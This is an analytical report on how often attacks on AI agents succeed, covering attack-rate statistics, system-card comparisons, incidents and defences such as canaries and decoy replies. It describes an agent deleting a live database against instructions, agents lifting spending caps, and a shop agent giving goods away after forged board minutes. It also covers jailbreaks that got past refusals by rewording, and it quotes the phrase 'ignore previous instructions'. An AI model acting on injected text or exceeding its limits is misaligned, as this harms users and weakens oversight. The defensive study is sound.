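Detection also limits how far the formula applies, since it assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability d. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

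p / (p + d − pd).

With p at 0.2% and d at 1%, this is 17%, however patient the attacker is. Without detection, the attacker would succeed eventually.

### What zero successes prove

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest protection for agents that use a browser. It combines probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In July, Anthropic reported that with auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each.

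That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Suppose an attacker with ten attempts could break a share q of all scenarios like these. The chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen scenarios would be (1 − q)^n. The largest q that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 129 scenarios, the test shows with 95% confidence that the attackers could break at most about 2.3% of scenarios.

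The ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios are not independent tests. If the agent handles a certain kind of web page safely, it may resist all ten for the same reason. Putting all 1,290 attempts into the formula would give a limit of 0.23%, which would overstate the evidence. The second run of the test, in which Opus 5 did not reason first, doesn't double the evidence, because it used the same 129 scenarios.

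The limit also applies only to scenarios and attackers like the ones tested. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack, so the test was harder than ordinary browsing in that respect. It may also have been easier in another, because the browser test in the September card used attacks that testers had first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode in any of the 110 scenarios, which limits the true share to 2.7% for these attacks. That result is weak evidence of how often an attacker who has practised against auto mode would succeed.

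One success would have raised the upper limit only from 2.7% to 4.2%. That is the limit for an earlier model, Fable 5, which failed in one of the same 110 scenarios with auto mode on. A developer who wanted to show that attackers could break fewer than one scenario in 1,000 would need about 3,000 varied scenarios without a failure.

A perfect score can also come from an unrepresentative sample. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and can pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's test against the newer Shade attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without one successful attack, and all the successes came through Opus 4.8. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered. It may have passed the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those too.

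OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a set of difficult hacking exercises, the model never attacked a decoy it was supposed to leave alone. OpenAI similarly cautions that this does not establish that the model would respect every limit on its authority in real use.

### A small rate across a million attempts

An attacker who sends a million malicious emails to AI assistants, with a 0.2% success rate, compromises 2,000 people on average. Clustering changes how the successes are distributed but not this average.

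If the assistants' responses were independent, the number of victims would almost certainly be between 1,800 and 2,200. But the assistants may all run the same model and receive the same email, so their responses may not be independent. At the other extreme, each new email might have a 0.2% chance of working on every assistant and otherwise work on none, which would still average 2,000 victims per million. The attacker could test the email privately and send it only if it worked.

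To keep the chance of any success in a million independent attempts below 5%, a developer would need to limit the attack's success rate to about one in 20 million per attempt. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 58 million independent test attempts, with none of them succeeding. A test with a few thousand attempts is far too small for a harm that nobody can tolerate even once.

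These calculations count attacks, not ordinary uses of the system. If an agent reads a million web pages and one in 10,000 contains an attack, it meets 100 attacks. At a 0.2% success rate, the expected number of successes is 0.2. Calculating the number of victims from a published attack success rate therefore also requires an estimate of how often people attack the system.

### Comparing developers

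Gray Swan's benchmark allows a rough comparison of models from different companies. By September, it had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to about 1,800. The table uses figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards to show the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios.

| Model | Developer | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
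| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Anthropic's models did best on both versions, and OpenAI's newer model did much better than its predecessor. But the rate for Opus 5 more than doubled when the benchmark changed, so a figure from one version is a poor guide to the other. Fable 5.1's result is also based on only five successes in 7,124 runs.

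The test conditions also differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have safeguards. This probably makes Anthropic's lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic also says that models attacked during the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, because some of the attacks suit those particular models, and it now leaves them out of its comparisons. A model released after the competitions has an advantage that could shrink once people start attacking it directly.

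OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's July benchmark rank the robustness of the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red had average success rates at indirect prompt injection of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The tests used different attacks and counted successes differently, and neither order is obviously the right one.

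OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the attacker's success rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 0.21% is for a single query, while the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark is for 15 attempts with different attacks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, which makes Gray Swan's benchmark better evidence of how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

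Anthropic and OpenAI both improved on their earlier models, but a headline can hide setbacks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes researchers' criticism that Anthropic reported weaker resistance to prompt injection "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers also found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. In the browser test Anthropic published in July, attackers broke Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Both results are accurate, but reporting only one would mislead.

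Published figures can also contain mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in September that Gray Swan had accidentally left reasoning on in some tests labelled as having it off. The correction raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 without reasoning in computer use from 0.39% to 3.57% of attempts, and the number of broken scenarios from one to four.

Both companies have since released newer models, so the table does not rank the best systems at the end of 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's November release, and that card again has a section on prompt injection. The September rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cannot be assumed to hold for their successors, because Anthropic's newer models have not always been more robust than its older ones.

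### What a security claim needs to state

Anthropic warns in both of its cards against relying on fixed sets of known attacks. A claim about security therefore has to describe the attacker, including what they knew about the system and whether they could practise on it. It also has to give the number of attempts, since Sol's result on the same benchmark was 3.1% or 20.0% depending on that number.

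The success rate also depends on the surface, the kind of environment in which the agent works. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. But Shade, which had trained on its test scenarios, did far better in coding than in computer use. A developer can't assume that the surface most vulnerable to one attacker will be the most vulnerable to another.

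The claim must also specify the safeguards in place, including those meant for other purposes. In July, the older version of Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding. In September, the rate was 2.68%, probably because Anthropic had switched on a safeguard against misuse, the classifier for hacking requests, which passed 57% of the requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The rate for Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to another model, stayed at about 0.3%.

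Finally, anyone making the claim has to specify whether it counts attempts or scenarios. With probes switched on, the newer version of Shade succeeded in 18.21% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding, down from 90.93%. That reduction helps if a defender can stop an attacker after a few failures, but the probes did not protect any of the 40 scenarios from an attacker with 200 attempts.

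## What has happened when people targeted automated systems in real use?

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in tests. Well-documented cases from real use are much rarer. One of the clearest involves a share-trading program that followed rules its programmers had written.

### A share-trading program in Oslo

In 2007, the brokerage Timber Hill was running a program on the Oslo stock exchange that offered to buy and sell certain shares all day. It asked slightly more for a share than it paid, and earned the difference. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how two day traders independently found the program's weakness, which was that it moved both prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands.

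The traders first bought a large block of shares from the program at its normal price, then several small lots. The program raised its prices after each purchase. Finally, the traders sold everything back. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner, sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 krone after each purchase. A trader who buys 1,000 shares and then four lots of 10 pays 105,140 kroner. The program now pays 104 kroner a share, so if it takes all 1,040 shares at that price, the trader makes 3,020 kroner before fees. In practice, the program lowered its prices as the shares came back, and the traders sometimes lost money.

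Finextra names the two men as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They needed only a home computer, an online broker and enough money for the first block of shares. They could query the program only by trading with it, but they didn't need many trades. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age. Neither man had to quote prices all day, as the program did. They did need shares that few other people were trading, because another buyer or seller could spoil the pattern.

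Over about four months, the two traders made roughly 400,000 kroner before fees in 72 episodes, or about 5,500 kroner per episode. Their trading set off automatic alarms at the exchange, which halted trading in one of the shares in March 2008. Timber Hill's program had been changing its prices after every trade, regardless of size, and the company stopped it from doing so. Because the fault was in a written rule, the company could remove it without retraining anything.

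A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010 and confiscated 270,000 kroner, about $47,000 at the rate TradeWinds used. An appeal court acquitted them, and in 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. The prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), stressed in *Robotsaken* that all five judges thought the men had manipulated the market. The majority still acquitted them, with some doubt, because they had traded openly and done the wider market little harm. The lead judge added that a company might sensibly choose an imperfect program and accept some losses to people who work out how it works, if a better program would cost more.

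The dissenting judge replied that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped. The program could not change until the people in charge of it noticed, so the two men could continue for months. He also doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered, since a manager at the bank DnB had complained to the exchange several times about price swings that affected the bank's products.

### A malware detector and a video game

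Cylance's antivirus software used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious, and it could recognise malicious programs it had never seen before. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the security company Skylight Cyber changed a single byte of a well-known hacking tool. Cylance still caught the tool, but Skylight thought more than half of competing products would have missed it.

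Cylance scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. The altered tool scored −852. When the researchers added text from a popular video game to the file, the score rose to 999, and the tool still worked. Spammers had beaten early word filters in much the same way.

The researchers had far better access than an ordinary customer of an online service, because they could take apart the copy of Cylance on their own computer and run its scoring code on any file. The code measured 7,000 properties of each file, too many to study one by one, but they found a short list of programs, including the game, that Cylance treated as special cases. They guessed that Cylance had trained its model to accept the game and that the model had learned to rate any file containing the game's text as safe.

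Skylight's researchers had long experience of evading antivirus software but described themselves as "not AI experts". They only had to find one feature that Cylance relied on too heavily when judging files safe, which they could do without being better than Cylance at telling good files from bad. Finding it took skill, but anyone could then add the same text to other malware.

Skylight got 88.5% of 384 malicious files past the detector by adding the text several times. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, gives a lower figure of 50% from Cylance's own tests in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), but concludes that an attacker would need little effort either way. Neither Skylight nor the center mentions any criminal use of the trick, so the case is a demonstration against a product in real use, with no confirmed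 victims.

Three days after learning of the problem, Cylance released a patch that removed the properties that were easiest to tamper with and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the game's text from working and to make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining properties. Seven weeks later, in September, Skylight reported that the original trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this.

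### An office shop run by a language model

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to outwit an AI agent that ran a small shop in their newsroom. The agent, Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers in the office chat. Joanna Stern, who looked after the shop, described the experiment in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

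The first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at first followed its rules strictly. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

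The second version used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had another AI agent as its chief executive. For a while it refused discounts and special requests. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all profit-making. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

Unlike the Go attacker, the journalists could surely have done their target's simple job of selling snacks. They won because they were persistent and Claudius could not reliably check what they told it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, because it made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The set-up made this worse, because anyone could talk to the agent that set prices.

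Anthropic had already tried several remedies in its own offices. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a lot. Using a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

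The money was real, but the owner had invited the attack and added no special defences against manipulation. Both models are old by late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can become competent at ordinary business and still be easy to cheat, but weak evidence of how often current agents lose money to people who mean harm.

### Prompt injection on the open web

Attackers do not publicise their attempts, so researchers have searched web pages for the instructions they leave for AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, which found 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

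The sites' own operators, not intruders, had written about 81% of these instructions, and only 220 came from users' comments and other posts. In a slightly larger collection, thousands were meant to protect a site's content or expose AI programs that visited it, and about 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most common instruction was to produce random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on pages that contained such instructions. The models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. These attacks were fixed and targeted no particular model, so an attacker who practised on one product could do much better.

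Google found a similar mixture in a search it described in April 2026. Most of the instructions were pranks or attempts to promote a business, guide AI systems, or keep them away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. The number classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both searches began with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would miss attacks with less obvious wording. They also covered public web pages, whereas an attacker targeting a particular victim might prefer an email or a shared document.

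Later reports suggest that criminals have become more interested in these attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

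Check Point, another security company, measured the highest frequency. Its detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). That is more than a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, but they counted web pages rather than prompts. A detection may also be a security test or a false alarm, and even a real attack may fail.

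### Demonstrations and losses

Two catalogues of incidents separate attacks that caused harm from those that researchers demonstrated. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied 199 incidents involving AI agents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026. Researchers' demonstrations accounted for 89 of them, including 76 prompt injections. Another 72 caused harm in real use, but only two of those were prompt injections.

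Ordinary mistakes account for most of the known harm from agents, and 62 of the 72 harmful incidents involved no attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, from 2022 to September 2026, and a wider range of events. It counts harm only if a real person or organisation suffered it.

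| How the event became known | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 harmful attacks in the first row don't necessarily contradict Wang, Alam and colleagues, who found only ten harmful incidents that involved an attacker. The registry also includes attacks that exposed an AI system's data and cases in which a person acted on what an AI system produced, so many of its records don't involve an attacker fooling an agent into a harmful action.

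A demonstration can still reveal a serious weakness. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data, but Kumar and colleagues found no record of any customer harmed by it. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a similar attack on the assistant of a bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent a customer €0.02 with instructions hidden in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the instructions and could deliver a convincing scam message inside the bank's app. The account comes from the company that did the testing, which sells protection for AI agents.

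Researchers have also got agents to move money. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine out of ten frontier models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps. This was also an experiment, and no customer lost money.

### Why are there so few confirmed losses?

Some demonstrations are on record because researchers look for prompt injections and publish the ones that work. Of the 336 registry records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 75 came from a single source, and none of those 75 involved real harm. The number of demonstrations therefore depends heavily on how much a few people search for them.

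Criminals also need attacks to be profitable. Google argues that attackers used to consider prompt injection exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. An assistant that only summarises web pages gives an attacker little to steal. Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to reduce their costs.

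Criminals often have easier options. Skylight Cyber wrote that its researchers had always been able to get a particular malicious file past a particular antivirus product, so the text from the video game only saved them work. Similarly, a criminal can already send bank customers a scam message by email, although a message from the bank's own assistant would be more believable.

Real attackers also tend to work under worse conditions than laboratory ones, and may not know which model will read their message. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt past incidents and ran five current models on them. For every model, prompt injections caused less harm than incidents without an attacker. But the researchers replayed known attacks, and an adaptive attacker could do better.

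Detection probably stops some attacks before they become expensive. The Oslo traders had to repeat their trick dozens of times to make much money, and the repetition set off the exchange's alarms. An attacker who needs to succeed only once, for instance to steal a password, would leave much less of a pattern.

Nobody knows how many losses go unreported. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry cannot show how many events went undetected or undisclosed, and that its figures are not failure rates. A company may choose not to disclose a loss, and a victim may never notice one. If hidden text leads an assistant to recommend one shop over another, the customer sees only an ordinary recommendation. Direct financial losses can also go unnoticed for a while, as at Timber Hill, where the two traders used the same trick for about four months.

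## Which conditions of deployment favour the attacker, and can the defender change them?

In some attacks on AI systems, the attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time, as security professionals often say. In others, nearly the reverse is true. Which applies depends on what the attacker gains by succeeding and loses by failing.

### When one success is enough

The saying fits best when a single success does all the damage and nobody can undo it. If a planted instruction gets an assistant to email a customer's password to a thief, the customer is harmed even if the assistant ignored the previous thousand. The saying fits less well when the defender can reverse the harm, as the newsroom did when it returned the PlayStation that its shop agent had bought.

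Many attacks also take a long series of steps, any of which may give the attacker away. If each step has an independent chance d of raising an alarm, the chance of completing m steps unnoticed is

(1 − d)^m.

The attacker has to go unnoticed at every step, because the defender only has to notice once. If the chance of detection at each step, d, is 5%, an attacker completes one step unnoticed 95% of the time, 20 steps 36% of the time and 100 steps 0.6% of the time.

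Real intrusions can be very long. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) puts the intrusion at roughly 17,600 automated actions over four and a half days. If each action had a one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would have been 83%.

Defenders can add alarms by planting decoys, called canaries, that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. One example is an access key that opens nothing but alerts its owner when someone tries it. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX, an AI attack tool, touched a canary in all 59 test runs, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and ran the tests in its own cloud accounts, so the result may not carry over to a real company's network.

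An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it in time, so the attacker regains the advantage if the only person who can respond is asleep. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that AI attackers took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, leaving defenders about eight minutes to respond.

### The Fable 5 patch

An attacker who faces a frozen model can choose an attack after the defence is set, and can study the model until it changes. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can patch it for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

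According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic says it shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

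The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy. In the account that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers gave the model code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review it for security issues, but Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

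Anthropic argues that this was a minor bypass. In one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Moussouris and other outside security professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do.

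Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique and reports that the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure is for a fixed attack using one known technique. KataGo's patches also worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past them. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for an attacker who knows about the new classifier and tries to get round it.

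The security company 0DIN had already found 11 other jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 before the shutdown, according to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). A classifier that targets the Amazon technique would not necessarily stop any of them, though the number of jailbreaks is little indication of how much harm each one allows. FAR AI's July tests are better evidence about the safeguards as a whole. They came after the patch and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the attacks they used did not adapt to the model either.

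The patch's new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If one coding request in 10,000 were an attack and a filter wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every attack. Moussouris complains of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This band of requests, which it calls a safety margin, is meant to stop someone who gets slightly past the classifiers from reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this band. The margin should help against narrow jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak would get past it and reach the dangerous material as well.

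Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. According to CybersecAsia, Apostol Vassilev, who led the work on the US government's taxonomy of attacks, argues more generally that no finite set of safeguards can guarantee protection against attackers who adapt. If so, a developer has to keep patching, and its defence depends on finding and fixing each weakness before attackers have made much use of it.

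### Identical copies and different models

A developer can patch every copy at once because the copies are identical, but for the same reason one attack can work on all of them. Using several different models limits the spread if attacks transfer poorly. Suppose four models each run a quarter of all shopping assistants, and an attacker has a web page that always fools one model. If the page fools each of the others with probability t, the average share of assistants it fools is

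¼ + ¾t.

If a defender divides its agents equally among four models, an attack that always succeeds against one model compromises 25% of the agents, plus any others it transfers to. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, 7% of jailbreaks transferred to another model, which would bring the total to about 30%. The deceptive pop-ups tested by Zhang and colleagues succeeded at least 84% of the time on other agents, which would bring it to at least 88%. Using several models would therefore be a good defence against the jailbreaks but a poor one against the pop-ups.

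A defender who buys systems from different suppliers may still get the same weaknesses. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from different teams than KataGo, but they misjudged rings of stones just as badly.

Using different models can even help the attacker. Suppose a company lets any of four models pay invoices, and each has an independent 10% chance of accepting a forged one. A thief who sends the invoice to all four has a 34% chance of fooling at least one. If all four had to approve the payment, the chance would be 0.01%, but that figure depends heavily on the models making independent mistakes, and they may not. In the newsroom shop, the agent and its AI chief executive both accepted the same forged minutes.

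### Query limits and practice

Searching for an attack usually takes many queries, so a developer can slow the search by limiting queries or banning accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. On average, the attacker loses about five accounts before the first success. If new accounts are free, the bans hardly matter. If each one requires a verified identity that costs the attacker $200, the bans add about $1,000 to the cost of the search.

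The query limit also has to be low. Nasr and colleagues' breeding search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a limit of 1,000 would have made no difference. A limit of ten would have weakened it badly but would annoy ordinary users. Even that would not have stopped Yin and colleagues' small attacker, which often succeeded within ten tries because its training was already complete.

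An attacker can do much of this learning by practising on an open model on their own computer, where the target's developer can't see them, limit their queries or ban them. What they learn may not work on the target, but imperfect transfer gives little protection against someone with many attacks to try. If 7% of jailbreaks transfer, an attacker who tries 33 of them has a 91% chance that at least one works, assuming they are independent. The chance is lower if they all rely on the same trick.

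Developers can reduce transfer by training new models to resist known attacks. Hall reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the shutdown interrupted testing, but the trend suggests that old jailbreaks are becoming less useful to attackers.

### Predictable answers

A model that always refuses in the same few words makes an automated search easier, because a program can recognise the refusal and try another prompt. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) models an attacker who uses one program to write prompts and another, called the judge, to pick out replies that look like successes. The attacker then checks a few of these by hand. The paper shows that if the defender simply blocks the attacks it detects, the attacker's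 chance of success can approach 100% as the number of queries grows.

One proposed defence is to answer detected attacks with friendly, relevant text that looks like a success but contains nothing useful. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 prompts, and 50 of them get harmful replies past the filter. The attacker's judge flags these 50 and, by mistake, 100 harmless replies. A third of the flagged replies are harmful, so an attacker who checks ten at random has a better than 98% chance of finding at least one.

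Now suppose the filter sends misleading replies to the attacks it detects, and the judge accepts 800 of those replies. Only 50 of the 950 candidates are then real successes, and the chance of finding at least one within ten checks falls to 42%. Sending more prompts wouldn't help, because the number of fakes would grow as fast as the number of real successes.

In tests with three published attack programs, misleading replies nearly eliminated verified successes. This is compatible with the finding by Bayoumi and colleagues that hiding a model's replies barely slowed an attacker, because their attacker still learned reliably whether each attempt had failed, and misleading replies take away that information.

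The method doesn't work against attackers who can easily check the result, as Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge. For example, a thief who asks an agent to transfer money can see whether the money has arrived. If the filter mistook an honest user for an attacker, that user would also get a plausible but useless answer and might not realise it.

Randomness makes a system harder to predict, but it can also help the attacker. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks. If it always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, resending a blocked prompt is useless. If it decides at random each time, an attacker who keeps resending the prompt has a better than even chance of getting it through within 14 tries. It would make more sense to randomise once per customer, for instance by giving each customer a different combination of filters. An attack developed on the attacker's own account might then fail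 on the victim's.

A system that remembers past queries can detect attacks that no single query reveals. An attacker's search may send hundreds of variations on one forbidden request, which few honest users would do. Memory could also help when an attacker splits a request into pieces. CybersecAsia describes research led by the Alan Turing Institute on tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The system under test rejected most openly malicious requests but complied with all of them when the researchers broke them into harmless-looking steps. A filter that checks each step separately would probably miss such an attack. Attackers can respond to memory by spreading the steps across several accounts, so the developer also needs a way to link accounts used by the same attacker.

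### Decoys for AI attackers

When the attacker is itself an AI system, the defender can look for its weaknesses. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) describes 773 test runs in which AI agents tried to break into a cloud computing account. Each agent began with limited permissions and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Every run included ordinary canaries, and in some runs Tracebit added one or all of nine traps, which it calls context bombs.

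One trap was a fake security report that described the real targets as canaries. Another was a set of encrypted files that took real work to crack. These are the results for all nine traps together, across seven models:

| Measure | Canaries only | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
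| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Tracebit's headline figures are a 91% drop in objectives completed per run and a 23-fold rise in cost per objective. For an attacker who needs only one objective, the more relevant figure is the share of runs that completed any, which fell from 99% to 19%. The cost per objective rose so much mainly because the agents completed fewer objectives. The cost of a run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model.

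Results also varied widely between models. Four of the seven reached no objective in 40 runs with all the traps, but OpenAI's Astra reached at least one in eight of its ten runs. Astra's average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and its objectives fell from 2.4 to 1.1 per run, so each objective cost about nine times as much. An attacker can choose which model to use, so Astra's results are a better guide to the threat than the average across models.

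Some traps worked very differently on different models. When the only addition was a fake report that called real targets decoys, the four weakest models reached an objective in two of 40 runs, down from 39. Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report present, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*. This may be because naming the real targets, even as decoys, revealed their location to a sceptical reader.

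In an earlier, simpler version of the idea, Tracebit hid a short string in a decoy secret to trigger the attacking model's safety training, so that it refused to continue. Across 152 runs with five models, the rate of full account takeover fell from 36% to 1%. The method fails against an open model whose safety training the attacker has removed.

Tracebit's engineers have much the same advantage over these models as the Go attacker had over KataGo. Tracebit says they build a trap, run the attacking models against it, check whether the models' scores change, and then adjust the trap. The models can't adapt, so the results measure how well the traps work against attackers who haven't prepared for them. Tracebit expects its research to end up in models' training data and has already found more capable models harder to deceive. A tougher test would warn the models, as *A Gingerbread House for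 LLM Agents* (2026) does by telling its attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts.

An attacker who suspects a decoy, such as a fake key, can check it before using it. Gans shows that a defender who makes decoys as tempting as possible gives attackers the strongest reason to check. Suppose an attacker gains $1,000 by using a real key and loses $1,000 by using a fake one. If half the keys are fake, an attacker who uses one untested breaks even on average, and would pay up to $500 for a perfect test. If only 20% are fake, the test is worth $200. Gans also finds that cheaper checking can reduce the number of alarms without reducing attacks on real keys.

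Checking takes effort too, and some decoys exploit this. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) studies fake bugs that a defender plants in software to distract AI agents looking for real ones. The expected effort wasted on a decoy is the chance that an agent investigates it multiplied by the effort the investigation takes. A simple fake bug that half of all agents investigate for 40 minutes wastes an average of 20 minutes per agent. A more elaborate one might take two hours to rule out but look so unlikely that only 10% of agents try, which wastes an average of 12 minutes.

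### What an attack earns

All these measures affect an attacker's profit. Let p be the chance of success against one target, G the gain from a success, C the cost of finding the attack, r the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. The expected profit from attacking one target is

pG − C − rL.

An attacker who reuses the same attack pays for the search only once. With n targets, the expected profit is

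n(pG − rL) − C.

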